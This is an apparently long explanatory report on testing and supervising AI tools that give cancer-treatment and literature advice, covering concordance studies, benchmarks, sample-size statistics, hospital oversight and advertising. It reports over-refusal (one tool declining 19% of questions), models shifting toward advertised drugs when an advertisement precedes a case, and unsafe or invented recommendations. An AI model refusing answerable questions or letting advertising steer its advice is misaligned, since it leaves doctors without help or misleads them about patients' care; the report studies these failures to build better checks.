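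Agreement was lowest for a patient with a high-grade rhabdomyosarcoma (a cancer related to muscle) behind the knee. The 21 centres proposed 18 different plans. Only three plans were proposed by more than one centre, each by two, so three of the 210 possible pairs of centres agreed. All three of these plans began with chemotherapy and included surgery. One added heat treatment, and another added isolated limb perfusion, which sends a high dose of drugs through the limb alone.

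### Four models take the same cases

Li and colleagues gave the five cases to four language models in February 2025. They told each model to act as a panel of German sarcoma specialists and asked about each case 21 times, in a new chat each time, to match the 21 centres. The last column below shows how many centres had chosen the model's most frequent plan for each case, added up across the five cases.

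| Model | Cases where its usual plan was the centres' most common | Matching centre decisions, out of 105 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3 of 5 (60%) | 32 |
| OpenAI o1 | 2 of 5 (40%) | 19 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 1 of 5 (20%) | 14 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1 of 5 (20%) | 13 |

Claude matched 32 of the 105 decisions, close to the maximum of 36 that a model could reach by giving the most common plan every time. Li and colleagues call this alignment suboptimal, but the average sarcoma centre chose the most common plan about 34% of the time, and Claude did better by that measure.

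Claude's score for agreeing with the majority is hard to accept as evidence that it is better at treating sarcoma. For a liposarcoma in the groin, it recommended radiotherapy followed by surgery all 21 times. No centre combined surgery with radiotherapy alone, but ten combined it with both radiotherapy and chemotherapy. The score can't show whether an unusual plan like Claude's is a reasonable alternative or a serious mistake.

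The ranking of the models also depends on how finely researchers sort the plans. Li and colleagues repeated the comparison, ignoring heat treatment and whether other treatments came before or after surgery. All four models then matched the centres' most common plan in three of the five cases, so Claude no longer led. The order of treatment and surgery can matter a great deal for a patient, but a doctor who only wants to know whether to refer for radiotherapy might prefer the coarser score.

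Claude gave the same plan in all 21 runs of every case, including the groin tumour, where no centre agreed with its advice. OpenAI o1 and DeepSeek-R1 were much less consistent, producing the usual plan in a median of 47.6% of runs. Consistency is useful because two doctors who describe the same patient should get the same advice. It depends partly on temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into the choice of words. The researchers set it to zero for Claude but could not change it for o1.

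Both measures looked excellent for a low-grade liposarcoma at the back of the abdomen. All four models recommended surgery alone in every run, as did 11 of the 21 centres. But the prompt also asked for the best alternative, and a test that scored only the main recommendation would have missed two errors in those answers. For the liposarcoma, three of the models nearly always suggested observation, although the tumour was already interfering with the patient's digestion. Li and colleagues call that clearly inaccurate. For the tumour behind the knee, DeepSeek-R1 suggested amputation in 18 of 21 runs, although the German guideline requires doctors to explore every way of saving the limb first.

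The study included only five cases, and the models were given only a selection of each patient's images. It also provides little evidence about sarcomas that have already spread and stopped responding to an anthracycline.

### What agreement with a board can show

The problem remains with newer models. In *Large Language Models for Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making in Primary Liver Tumors*, Palzer, Genchev and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a tumor board in Aachen, Germany. For 50 patients with bile duct or gallbladder cancer, GPT-5.4 matched the board's decision 80% of the time and Claude 56%. For 50 patients with hepatocellular carcinoma, the most common cancer that starts in the liver, the figures were 66% and 38%.

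The board chose surgery for 28 of the 50 patients with bile duct or gallbladder cancer. A program that answered "surgery" every time would therefore have scored 56%, the same as Claude. Statisticians correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side picks each treatment. For GPT-5.4, *p*ₑ is about 0.36, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.36) ÷ (1 − 0.36) ≈ 0.69. Claude's kappa was 0.425, and the surgery-only program would get zero. Any concordance study should report kappa or a similar measure, especially if one treatment is chosen far more often than the others.

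Sensible caution can lower even a corrected score. In the bile duct group, Claude's most frequent answer was to ask for more tests, which it did for 22 patients, compared with three for the board. In 19 of the 50 patients, nobody had confirmed the diagnosis under a microscope. Some of Claude's requests may have been unnecessary, but a careful outsider might have made others. Palzer and colleagues state that they did not treat concordance as a measure of correctness, and they did not have anyone independently review the advice.

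The age of the cases also makes disagreements harder to interpret. The Aachen board made its decisions in 2022 and 2023, and both models came out in 2026. The researchers told the models to use only the clinical information available at the time, but a prompt can't remove what a model has learned from trials published since. If a model's recommendation differs from the board's, the model may be wrong, or the evidence may have changed.

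Concordance is still useful for some purposes. If 19 of 21 centres would operate and a tool recommends chemotherapy, someone should find out why. A hospital can also use concordance to check whether a tool follows local practice. But when the centres give 18 different recommendations, a low score is nearly meaningless, and so is a high score against any one centre.

### Watson for Oncology

In the 2010s, IBM sold hospitals a system called Watson for Oncology, which sorted cancer treatments into those it recommended, those to consider and those to avoid. Specialists at the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York set its reference answers, largely by writing example cases and choosing the treatment they would give, so the system reflected the preferences of a single hospital.

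Somashekhar and colleagues reported in 2018 that Watson agreed with a tumour board in Bengaluru, India, on 93% of 638 breast cancers. They counted a case as agreement if Watson recommended the board's treatment or listed it for consideration. Agreement with the board's original decisions had been 73%. The board then re-reviewed the cases where Watson had disagreed, without seeing its answers, to allow for newer treatments. Because the board didn't re-review the other cases, this second review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. In one Chinese study, agreement ranged from 96% for ovarian cancer to 12% for stomach cancer, which doctors in China often treat with different drugs from those used in New York.

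Also in 2018, the health news site STAT reported on internal IBM documents that described "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations. In one test case, a lung cancer patient was bleeding severely, and Watson suggested a drug that can cause serious bleeding. The hospital said that no patient had received the advice. According to the documents, the errors arose because Watson was trained on a small number of invented cases. Hospitals could not see such errors in a high concordance score, because an average over hundreds of ordinary breast cancers is almost no guide to Watson's advice for an unusual patient.

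### General models against clinical tools

Researchers can avoid relying on one board by using exam questions with fixed answers or by asking independent doctors to rate the responses. A study in *Nature Medicine* did both and led to a public dispute.

*Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, preprint, December 2025) compared the clinical tools OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI with the general models GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on two public tests. The journal version of 12 June 2026 replaced all three general models with newer ones and added a third test, so the preprint's scores are out of date.

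The first test used 500 MedQA questions, which are written in the style of the American medical licensing exam. The second used 500 items from HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health conversations, in which graders score responses against criteria written by physicians. The third used 100 questions that clinicians at NYU Langone Health in New York had typed into the hospital's private version of GPT. Twelve physicians rated the answers to these questions from 1 to 4 without knowing which system had produced them. The scores for the public tests come from TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*, and those for the clinicians' questions come from the journal's *Peer Review File*.

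| Test | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | OpenEvidence | UpToDate Expert AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (% correct) | 97.4 | 94.2 | 90.2 | 89.6 | 88.4 |
| HealthBench (out of 100) | 79.3 | 88 | 77 | 62.6 | 61.3 |
| Clinicians' questions (1 to 4) | 3.62 | 3.54 | 3.52 | 3.24 | 3.17 |

On MedQA, Claude beat OpenEvidence by three questions out of 500, which is no real difference. The gap on HealthBench is large, but OpenAI made that test and its own model came first. Another OpenAI model was the only grader in the original submission. After a reviewer objected, the researchers replaced it with a panel of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, all of which were also being tested. The reviewer replied that some circularity remained and that the physicians' ratings should be the main evidence.

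Those ratings are more convincing, but the experts agreed little on individual answers. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was only 0.10 to 0.20. Most disagreements were by a single point, and agreement improved when the researchers asked only whether an answer was acceptable. Yet all 12 physicians ranked the general models above the clinical tools overall.

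OpenEvidence's lowest score was for clarity, at 2.84, so unclear writing may explain part of its deficit. UpToDate refused to answer 19% of the questions, compared with 1% to 3% for the general models and OpenEvidence. A refusal scores badly when a good answer exists, but it could be the best response for a rare sarcoma with no usable evidence.

### The objections

According to Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, OpenEvidence demanded a retraction and a public apology. Its complaints are best considered separately because some are much stronger than others.

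The researchers had typed questions to the clinical tools into a web browser but used a programming interface, which lets software send questions directly, for the general models. Hidden instructions and length limits can differ between the two. The researchers answered that the clinical tools offered no public programming interface. That doesn't remove the problem, and a later study suggests that the method of access can affect scores. When the NOHARM researchers tested clinical AI products both ways on a subset of their cases, every product they could compare scored worse when questions were typed by hand than when they were sent through the programming interface. The two rounds of testing took place at slightly different times, which may explain some of the difference.

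A second complaint was that the general models may have seen the public test questions in training, a problem known as contamination. The researchers accept that this is possible for MedQA and HealthBench, but reply that the models ranked much the same on the clinicians' questions, which had not been published. This is a good answer, but keeping questions secret makes the result harder to check. The researchers released only sample questions, and UpToDate complained that outsiders can't reproduce the result.

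OpenEvidence also alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest, claiming that the researchers had asked for access to its software to power a competing in-house product and that the paper appeared after the company refused. Eric Oermann, the senior researcher, told Spichak that the team had disclosed its relevant interests as the journal required and stood by the study. If true, the allegation wouldn't explain why 12 physicians who couldn't see the systems' names preferred the same three, but it would be a reason to examine more closely how the team chose the questions. The questions came from people who had decided to ask a general chatbot, and doctors may take different ones to a literature-search tool.

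Since then, another preprint has found that OpenEvidence performed better than the general models. Spichak notes that the company helped to develop and carry out the preprint's data collection and paid the physicians who rated the answers. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who was not involved in the *Nature Medicine* study, told him that overall rankings favour general models because they are more fluent and conversational.

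The study never compared the quality of the tools' citations, which is its most important gap for an oncologist with a sarcoma patient. A reviewer raised this gap, but OpenEvidence did not. The oncologist could get a clear, well-rated answer from Gemini and have more trouble checking it.

There is little other evidence to settle the matter. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review published in *npj Digital Medicine* in August 2026, covered only 11 studies. It accepted tests in simulated as well as real clinical settings. Its search of four databases ended in January 2026, too early to include the *Nature Medicine* study. The products have also changed. GPT-5.4 came out three months before the paper did, and OpenEvidence launched new models in September.

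### Scoring harm instead of agreement

The NOHARM benchmark, which Wu and colleagues built from doctors' questions to specialists, handles disagreement better than comparing a tool's answer with a single plan. For each case, three physicians independently rated every plausible action from 1 to 9. Leaving out an action they rated 7 or higher counts as a harmful omission, and recommending one they rated 3 or lower counts as a harmful act. Tools aren't penalized for recommending or omitting actions rated 4 to 6. The physicians could also mark actions as equivalent alternatives, so a tool doesn't lose points for choosing a different but equally good antibiotic. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians gave the action the most extreme rating.

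The main score combines precision (the share of a tool's recommendations that are appropriate) and recall (the share of appropriate actions that the tool recommends). Both give more weight to severe errors.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A tool with 90% precision and 50% recall would have an F1 score of about 64% (2 × 0.9 × 0.5 ÷ 1.4), so a tool can't score well by making only a few safe recommendations and omitting the rest. Nearly all the systems had lower recall than precision.

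The raters were within two points of each other on 95.5% of the appropriate and inappropriate actions, which looks like much closer agreement than in the sarcoma ring trial. One reason is that Wu and colleagues kept a case only if every specialist who reviewed it approved both the case and the recommended answer. That is sensible for a benchmark, but it excludes the kind of case for which 21 centres produce 18 different plans. The ten specialties include haematology but not oncology.

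A language model grades each answer by picking out the actions in it and matching them to the rated list. It agreed with physicians slightly better than they agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.80 compared with 0.78). This works because the physicians have already made the difficult judgements. When language models score medical answers outright, they may barely agree with each other. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites work by Nasser that found an alpha of about 0.04 between AI judges. The NOHARM grader often marks an action as omitted when the answer implies it but doesn't state it, which probably inflates the error rates somewhat.

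Wu and colleagues were also more careful about contamination. They published some cases and kept others private, then deliberately let two models memorise the published ones. Both models then scored nearly perfectly on the published cases but not on the private ones. No system in the real test showed that pattern.

NOHARM ranks the four clinical tools above the general models, the reverse of the *Nature Medicine* result. The two studies used different questions and scoring, and partly different products. NOHARM rewards complete advice and had direct software access to the clinical tools. The *Nature Medicine* study asked doctors which answers they liked and penalised unclear writing. I don't expect either ranking to predict how well a tool finds four papers on clear-cell sarcoma.

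Testing an AI tool alone does not show how much physicians will use it or how well they could do with its help. In the randomised part of NOHARM, some of the 101 physicians had access to AI but made little use of it, and those who did use it gained more. The physicians who chose to use it may have differed in other ways, so the comparison by actual use is weaker than the comparison by assigned group. If the physicians had adopted everything GPT-5.4 suggested to them, their plans would have scored higher than either their own answers or the model's.

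Companies have been quick to use the study. Mullie (2026), in *Doximity Outranks OpenEvidence, Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study*, announced a win for his own company, although the researchers found no statistically significant differences in severe errors among the four clinical tools. OpenEvidence (2026) advised skepticism about the benchmark and pointed to a figure that measures popularity. Physicians who could choose their resources used its tool in 22.3% of their responses, compared with 19.8% for all other outside chatbots combined. PPC Land still gives a worst severe-error rate of 22.2% across 31 models, which comes from the first version of the study. The current version replaces it with 24.6%, from a different set of systems.

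### Criteria for one patient

Cancer treatment needs more detailed scoring because the right action depends on many facts about the patient. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark on nasopharyngeal carcinoma, a cancer of the upper throat that is common in southern China and rare in Europe, and describe it in *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care*. They divided the records of 405 patients into 941 decisions, from the first tests to follow-up after treatment. For each decision they filled in templates with the patient's details, which produced 17,688 yes-or-no or graded criteria, about 19 per decision. The models saw only the information doctors had on the day of each decision.

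The 30 models did well at diagnosis but badly at staging, or working out how far the cancer has spread. GPT-5.1 scored 94.7 out of 100 on diagnosis decisions, 54.2 on staging and 94.3 on treatment. An overall average would have hidden the weakness in staging, which matters because a wrong stage can lead to the wrong treatment.

The criteria also score a tool's use of evidence separately from its decision, which can reveal when a tool quotes the right facts from a patient's record but chooses the wrong treatment. On treatment, the medical model Baichuan-M2-32B scored 90.6 for picking out the relevant facts but 69.3 for the decision itself. GPT-5.1 scored lower on the facts, at 82.6, but higher on the decision, at 94.3.

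Zhang and colleagues asked every question in three ways: as a focused task, as a broad request, and with a checklist of what the answer should cover. Broad requests lowered decision quality in all 30 models. Checklists raised it, but the models then made more claims that the record didn't support and broke more safety rules. An oncologist who types three facts and asks what to give next is making a broad request, so a test that uses only carefully written questions will probably overstate how well the tool works for her.

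Nasopharyngeal carcinoma suits this method because its treatment follows a well-defined path. For sarcoma, someone would first have to decide which of 18 plans deserve credit. The benchmark also tests reasoning from a patient's record, not literature search.

### A test for rare cancers

None of these studies tests the tasks a literature-search tool must perform for a rare cancer. A better test could use elements from several of them.

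When experts disagree, a test should accept several answers. Researchers could collect all the plans and ask every reference centre to rate each one on NOHARM's scale, rather than asking each centre for a single plan. A plan that most centres rate 7 or higher would earn full credit, even if few would choose it first. One that most rate 3 or lower would count as harmful. If the ratings for a plan are spread across the whole scale, it should not be scored, but the tool should get credit for telling the doctor that specialists disagree. The researchers should also score each centre against the others in the same way, so that a tool's score of 60%, for example, can be compared with the specialists' own scores.

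Some questions should have answers that have changed. Olaratumab and tazemetostat are obvious candidates, but tool developers now know about both, so the testers also need recent and less famous reversals. They should date each question and record when the evidence changed. They could measure how long a tool takes to update its answer by asking the same question a day, a week and a month after a withdrawal. They should also include old evidence that still holds, because otherwise a tool could pass by rejecting everything published before 2020.

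If a hospital controls the tool's search index, testers can add a retracted paper without its retraction notice and see whether the tool checks if the paper was retracted. They can't do that with a commercial product, so they would have to ask about topics on which a real retracted paper is one of the few sources. They also need to pair each question with a similar one that has only sound papers as sources, to catch tools that warn about sound papers. A tool that cites a retracted paper with a warning should score better than one that cites it without a warning, but it should still lose points if its recommendation depends on that paper.

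The test should also include questions with no good evidence. Librarians and specialists would search for a particular drug and sarcoma, for example, and confirm that nobody has published a result in patients. The correct response states that the search found nothing and suggests a reference centre or a trial. Here too the test needs a control, such as a sarcoma with one series of 11 patients, where refusing to answer would be a mistake. False answers and needless refusals should be scored separately. UpToDate's 19%, for example, is hard to interpret without knowing which kind of question it refused.

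Testers should give the tool each case in at least two forms, the full record and the short question a busy doctor would type, and run each form more than once. If a tool gives a dangerous answer in 5% of runs, testers will probably not see it in a single run. With 21 runs, the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − 0.95²¹ ≈ 66%.

In the last part, doctors work through cases with and without the tool, as in the trials of automation bias. This is by far the most expensive part, so it makes sense to run it only on tools that pass the earlier parts.

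### How many cases are enough

Rare cancers supply few cases, and a small test can look reassuring for no good reason. If a tool's true error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect score:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Cases, with no errors seen | The true error rate could be as high as |
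|---|---|
| 5, as in the ring trial | 45% |
| 12, like the oncology questions in OGCaReBench | 22% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

When a larger test finds no errors in *n* cases, the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate is roughly 3 ÷ *n*. An error rate of 3% may be tolerable for missing a minor follow-up test, but it is far too high for recommending a drug that could kill the patient. To lower the limit to 1% for chordoma alone, testers would need cases from four-fifths of the patients diagnosed in the European Union in a year.

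Pooling different rare cancers provides enough cases for a test, but the result then applies only to the group as a whole. If 300 pooled cases include three patients with clear-cell sarcoma, correct answers for all three are still compatible with an error rate of up to 63% in that disease.

Repeating questions doesn't help much either. Li and colleagues collected 105 answers from each model, but from only five cases, or 21 answers per case. A standard correction divides the number of answers by 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ, where *m* is the number of answers per case and ρ is how strongly those answers resemble each other, from 0 to 1. Claude gave identical plans every time a case was repeated, so ρ is 1 and its 105 answers are equivalent to 105 ÷ 21 = 5 independent ones. The same caution applies to NOHARM, whose 1,100 tasks come from 100 cases and their variants.

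It takes even more cases to show that one tool is safer than another. To distinguish a severe-error rate of 3% from one of 6%, with the usual 5% error risk and 80% power, testers would need

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.03 × 0.97 + 0.06 × 0.94) ÷ 0.03² ≈ 745

cases for each tool. They can manage with fewer if both tools answer the same questions, but a hundred cases will seldom be enough to rank two good products, whatever their press releases claim.

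With so few cases, testers of rare-cancer tools would do better to look for failures than to estimate a precise error rate. They can choose the cases most likely to cause trouble, such as those involving renamed tumours or withdrawn drugs, and publish every serious error they find. A hospital learns more from one confirmed recommendation of a withdrawn drug than from a perfect score on 12 easy questions. Testers would also have to repeat the work whenever the product changes. Tests of OpenEvidence finished in August 2026, for example, would have needed repeating in September. Each round would need questions the developers have never seen, and Wu and colleagues asked the clinical AI companies not to store the ones used in their tests.

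## Supervision in hospitals and clinics

Even a tool that does well in tests will sometimes be wrong about a rare cancer, because testers have too few cases to rule out uncommon errors. Hospitals need supervision to catch the errors that testing misses. Supervision means that someone able to detect an error sees the tool's answer in time to act on it.

Many sign-offs don't meet that definition. Suppose the tool recommends vemurafenib for the patient with clear-cell sarcoma. The oncologist orders it, and her head of department approves the order along with thirty others that afternoon. He has never treated this sarcoma and sees the drug's name but not the tool's answer or citations. The hospital will record two doctors' approvals, although neither doctor noticed that the cited trial enrolled only patients with a BRAF V600 mutation.

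A second reviewer helps most when they can catch errors that the first one can't. If two reviewers each catch 70% of errors and their misses are independent, 9% of errors (0.3 × 0.3) get past both. But if both read only the papers the tool cited, neither will discover another paper that contradicts them. It also helps if reviewers form their own view before they see the tool's answer, which reduces automation bias. Buhr and colleagues had their tumour board in Mainz do this.

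### Which check catches which error

| Check | Errors it can catch | What the reviewer needs | What it usually misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second search by a medical librarian | Outdated or missing evidence | The question and the tumour's current and former names | A wrong diagnosis |
| Pathology and molecular review | Wrong facts about the tumour | The tissue and the original laboratory report | A newer trial |
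| Tumour board or reference centre | Evidence that doesn't fit the patient | The full record, the scans and the cited papers | A paper that no member knows |
| Pharmacist review | Wrong doses and drug interactions | The order, all current medicines and earlier doses | A correct dose of the wrong drug |

The librarian should start from the oncologist's question rather than the tool's answer. She can search under "malignant melanoma of soft parts" as well as "clear-cell sarcoma", and include trial registers, meeting abstracts and regulators' warnings. She should also date the search, so a doctor reading the results in March knows they only run to January.

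The evidence for having a librarian search separately is indirect. When two AI systems tried to update a German-language lymphoma guideline, they cited at most three of the 26 publications that experts had added. This shows that people searching separately can find publications an AI search misses, but a librarian with two hours would find fewer than those experts, who were revising a whole guideline.

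Pathologists can catch errors that even a perfect literature search would make more convincing. In the Tübingen study of 138 sarcoma patients, ChatGPT named the wrong genetic alteration for one patient, a mistake anyone could have seen by comparing its answer with the laboratory report. If the report itself is wrong, someone has to examine the tissue again, as the French sarcoma network does for every suspected case. A second examination is especially useful for clear-cell sarcoma, which can look like melanoma under the microscope. Most clear-cell sarcomas have a fusion involving the gene EWSR1, whereas BRAF mutations are common in melanoma. A BRAF V600 mutation in a tumour diagnosed as clear-cell sarcoma would therefore be a reason to question the diagnosis as well as to consider vemurafenib.

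Tumour boards can check a cited trial against the patient's full case. Members of the Mainz board often noticed potentially dangerous information in the models' answers, which is some evidence that specialists catch such errors when they look for them. A local board may have nobody who has treated the disease, so a reference centre is the better choice for a rare cancer. Reference centres are better at rejecting evidence from the wrong disease than at choosing between two reasonable drugs. Even they can't guarantee the right plan, since 21 sarcoma centres often disagreed about the same five patients.

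Pharmacists already check chemotherapy orders against the patient's past doses and other medicines. A patient who has had six cycles of doxorubicin at 75 mg per square metre of body surface has received a total of 450 mg per square metre, about the level at which many hospitals stop giving the drug. A tool can't calculate this total from a note that the patient "had an anthracycline". A pharmacist would also notice if a patient was going to take vemurafenib with ondansetron, a nausea drug, because both can disturb the heart's rhythm. It is not known how many errors pharmacists catch in AI-suggested treatment.

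### What ESMO and the Joint Commission recommend

The European Society for Medical Oncology (ESMO) published *ESMO guidance on the use of Large Language Models in Clinical Practice* (ELCAP) in October 2025. A panel of 20 experts reached agreement through a Delphi process, in which members usually vote in several rounds and see the group's answers in between. The guidance's 23 statements cover chatbots for patients, tools for clinicians, and software that works in the background of hospital records.

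For clinicians' tools, ESMO (2025) asks for formal validation, openness about limitations and "explicit human accountability" for decisions. It says background systems also need continuous monitoring, and that hospitals should validate them again when processes or data sources change. A literature-search tool that reads the patient's record has features of both, so a hospital would be wise to follow both sets of recommendations. One reason is that gaps in a record can lead a model to invent clinical details, as Miriam Koopman, who co-wrote the guidance, says in ESMO Daily Reporter's *Harnessing Large Language Models in oncology*.

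Human accountability is necessary to settle who answers for a mistake, but it doesn't help an oncologist who has never seen the disease spot one. ESMO also leaves AI agents that act without direct prompts to future guidance. Its current guidance may still cover agents that only search and write reports, such as OpenEvidence's DeepConsult, but hospitals will have to decide this for themselves. According to ESMO Daily Reporter's *Shaping the use of AI in oncology*, ESMO wants its principles to outlast one or two generations of models, which is a good reason to keep them general.

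The American guidance gives hospitals more detail on monitoring. The Joint Commission, the main accreditor of American hospitals, wrote *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)* with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group of clinicians, companies and others. The guidance recommends that hospitals ask suppliers how they tested a tool and whether they will validate it on a sample that resembles the hospital's own patients. Once a tool is in use, hospitals should keep testing it, make sure it relies on up-to-date data, and report serious or repeated errors to their leaders and the supplier. Tools that inform clinical decisions need more frequent checks than administrative ones.

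Many hospitals can't do all this. Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen (2026), in *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, cite research in which 61% of American hospitals using AI had tested its accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested it for bias this way. The research covered AI and predictive models in general, so the figures for literature-search tools could be lower. Nearly two-thirds of American hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, and a small hospital is more likely to trust the supplier's assurances. Palmieri and colleagues also question whether thousands of hospitals should each repeat the same work. State agencies license doctors, so hospitals don't assess every doctor's competence from scratch, but no such agency exists for AI.

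CHAI followed the guidance with more detailed playbooks in late May 2026. Pennic (2026) reports that they are meant to suit small clinics as well as large academic centres. In June, the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification for hospitals, according to Digital Health Insights (2026). Hackensack Meridian Health in New Jersey was the first health system to earn it, as it announced in *HMH becomes first health system to earn Responsible Use of AI* (2026).

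The certification covers a hospital's governance, data management, monitoring and training. It does not validate individual AI products, as Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* notes. A certified hospital should be better at noticing and fixing problems, but certification is not evidence that the hospital's AI tool can find the right papers on a rare cancer such as clear-cell sarcoma.

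### Monitoring a tool after the hospital starts using it

A tool that passes a hospital's tests can later behave differently because the supplier has changed the model or the index. The hospital's contract should require notice of such changes, but the hospital shouldn't rely on notice alone. Staff can also enter a fixed set of questions every week and compare the answers with ones the hospital's specialists have agreed on. Some questions could concern drugs that have left the market, such as olaratumab and tazemetostat. Staff should ask all the questions in the tool's default setting, because busy doctors will use that setting.

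Suppose the hospital has 20 such questions and an update makes the tool wrong on 10% of similar ones. The chance that the tool gets at least one of the 20 wrong is 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%. If the update affects only 2%, the chance falls to 33%. Weekly questions are therefore likely to reveal an update that causes many errors but will probably miss one that causes few. They also need replacing occasionally, because a supplier could fix the answers to familiar questions without fixing the tool.

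The hospital should store every question and answer that affects treatment, with the date, the model's name and the sources it cited. The tool may answer the same question differently a month later, so without the original answer nobody can tell whether a mistake came from the tool or from a doctor who misread it.

Stored questions can contain private information. OpenEvidence (2024) warned on its website that HIPAA, the American health privacy law, did not cover users' questions, and it made users responsible for leaving out identifying details. The company now says it complies with HIPAA, according to Mint's *OpenEvidence becomes go-to AI assistant for nearly 65% of US doctors*. MaineHealth, a hospital group, still advised its doctors not to enter protected patient information. A hospital that wants to use patient records with the tool needs a contract that limits how the supplier may use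 them. The Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI also recommend encryption, regular reviews of who has opened the data, and a right to audit the supplier.

Doctors need an easy way to report errors, including those they caught before any harm. A report should include the AI's stored answer and state how the error was found. If pharmacists catch most of the reported errors, for example, the hospital may be missing errors that pharmacists can't see. The number of reports alone is a poor measure of safety, because staff on a ward with no reports may not be noticing errors.

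Hospitals should also keep a list of patients whose treatment depended on evidence that an AI tool found. When Ipsen withdrew tazemetostat in March 2026, such a list would have let a hospital contact every patient who was taking the drug because of an AI answer. Hospitals should record what happened to each patient, including those whose tumours kept growing. Publishing all the results would help correct the bias in case reports toward treatments that worked.

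### Why one hospital isn't enough

Even careful records won't reveal a pattern if the hospital rarely sees the disease. About 371 of the European Union's roughly 450 million people develop chordoma each year, so a hospital that serves 500,000 people can expect one new patient every two or three years.

Suppose a tool makes a serious error in 10% of its answers about chordoma. One error could look like bad luck, so the hospital waits for a second before it suspects a pattern. The chance of seeing at least two errors in *n* independent cases is

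1 − 0.9ⁿ − *n* × 0.1 × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹

This first exceeds 95% at 46 cases. The hospital would need more than a century to see that many patients.

A network covering all of France would see about 55 new chordoma patients a year, so it could reach 46 cases in about ten months if doctors used the same tool for every patient and recognised every error. If they recognised only half the errors, the network would need 93 cases, which would take about 20 months. The supplier will probably have changed the model by then, so networks can't rely on counting errors alone.

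A network can act on a single confirmed error, though. If a hospital in Lyon finds that a tool has confused clear-cell sarcoma with clear-cell sarcoma of the kidney, the other hospitals can test the tool for that mistake the same day. The network could also maintain one set of weekly questions, written by people who know the disease, so that small hospitals don't have to write their own. Hospitals would need to record the same basic facts, such as the tool, model, tumour subtype and type of error, to make their reports comparable.

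The Joint Commission and CHAI recommend voluntary, confidential reporting of errors to an independent organisation that looks for patterns across hospitals. For rare cancers, removing names may not protect the patient, because an age, a region and a very rare diagnosis can together identify someone. A network could share the type of error widely but limit access to the details.

### OpenEvidence at Mount Sinai

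On 31 March 2026, Mount Sinai Health System in New York announced that clinical staff would be able to use the AI literature search tool OpenEvidence inside Epic, its patient records software (Mount Sinai, 2026). The group has seven hospitals, more than 9,000 physicians and about 8,600 nurses. It described the project as the first large OpenEvidence deployment to include nurses and pharmacists as well as physicians.

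Wider access to AI search tools should help pharmacists look up unfamiliar drugs, but it could make their review less independent. If the oncologist gets a dose from OpenEvidence and the pharmacist checks it by asking OpenEvidence, both may get the same wrong number. The pharmacist should check the dose against the official label or the hospital's chemotherapy protocol instead.

The announcement doesn't describe any local testing, retesting or error reporting. Mount Sinai may well do all of these, since it has its own AI department and press releases seldom cover such details. But other hospitals can't use the announcement as a model for supervision.

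Cedars-Sinai adopted OpenEvidence in May and plans to add its own treatment protocols to it, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Cedars-Sinai gives clinicians enterprise access to OpenEvidence*. Avvenire's *Tutte i nodi di OpenEvidence* (2026) reports that clinicians at NYU Langone were using OpenEvidence on their own before the hospital formally adopted it. Hospitals that haven't approved a tool should therefore assume that some of their doctors use one anyway.

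### Drug advertising

OpenEvidence is free for doctors because advertisers pay for it. Realtid, citing the *Financial Times*, puts OpenEvidence's expected advertising revenue for 2026 at $400 million to $500 million. When NewYork-Presbyterian joined in July, the hospital groups already working with OpenEvidence were using the version with ads, according to Fierce Healthcare. The company was planning an ad-free version for large health systems.

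OpenEvidence claims an "impenetrable separation" between advertisements and answers. It states that the two run on unconnected systems, that advertisers can't influence answers, and that it clearly marks advertisements. Its August 2024 policy also allows contextual advertising, which matches what the user is reading, and native advertising, which resembles the content around it. An advertisement for a sarcoma drug could therefore appear beside an answer about sarcoma without breaking the policy.

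Medical journals have a stricter standard. EBSCO's *Are physicians easy prey?* quotes their editors' recommendations, which prohibit selling advertisements for placement beside editorial content on the same product. EBSCO benefits from the comparison because it sells a competing reference tool, but the standard is reasonable. Populer's *AI-powered CDS in medicine* summarises a Viewpoint in which Nina Singh and Michelle Mello call for clear labels, oversight by health systems and strict limits on targeting advertisements by query.

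Advertising could affect treatment by influencing the doctor or the model. Mahmud Omar and colleagues tested its effect on 12 language models by giving them 33 medical scenarios, with or without a labelled drug advertisement immediately before the case. When the models had to choose one of four drugs, they picked the advertised drug 47.6% of the time with the advertisement and 35.0% without it, according to HealthDay's *Advertising Influences Large Language Models' Drug Choices* (2026). Advertising did not clearly increase the choice of an inferior drug.

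These results don't show that advertisements change OpenEvidence's answers. If its systems are as separate as the company claims, the advertisements never reach its models. The study does show why that separation matters. The models in the study moved between reasonable options, so a doctor might not notice if the separation failed. Girish Nadkarni, the study's senior researcher, is Mount Sinai's chief AI officer. The researchers suggest that developers test their systems with and without advertisements, according to HealthDay's *AI Health Advice Can Be Influenced By Drug Advertising, Study Warns* (2026).

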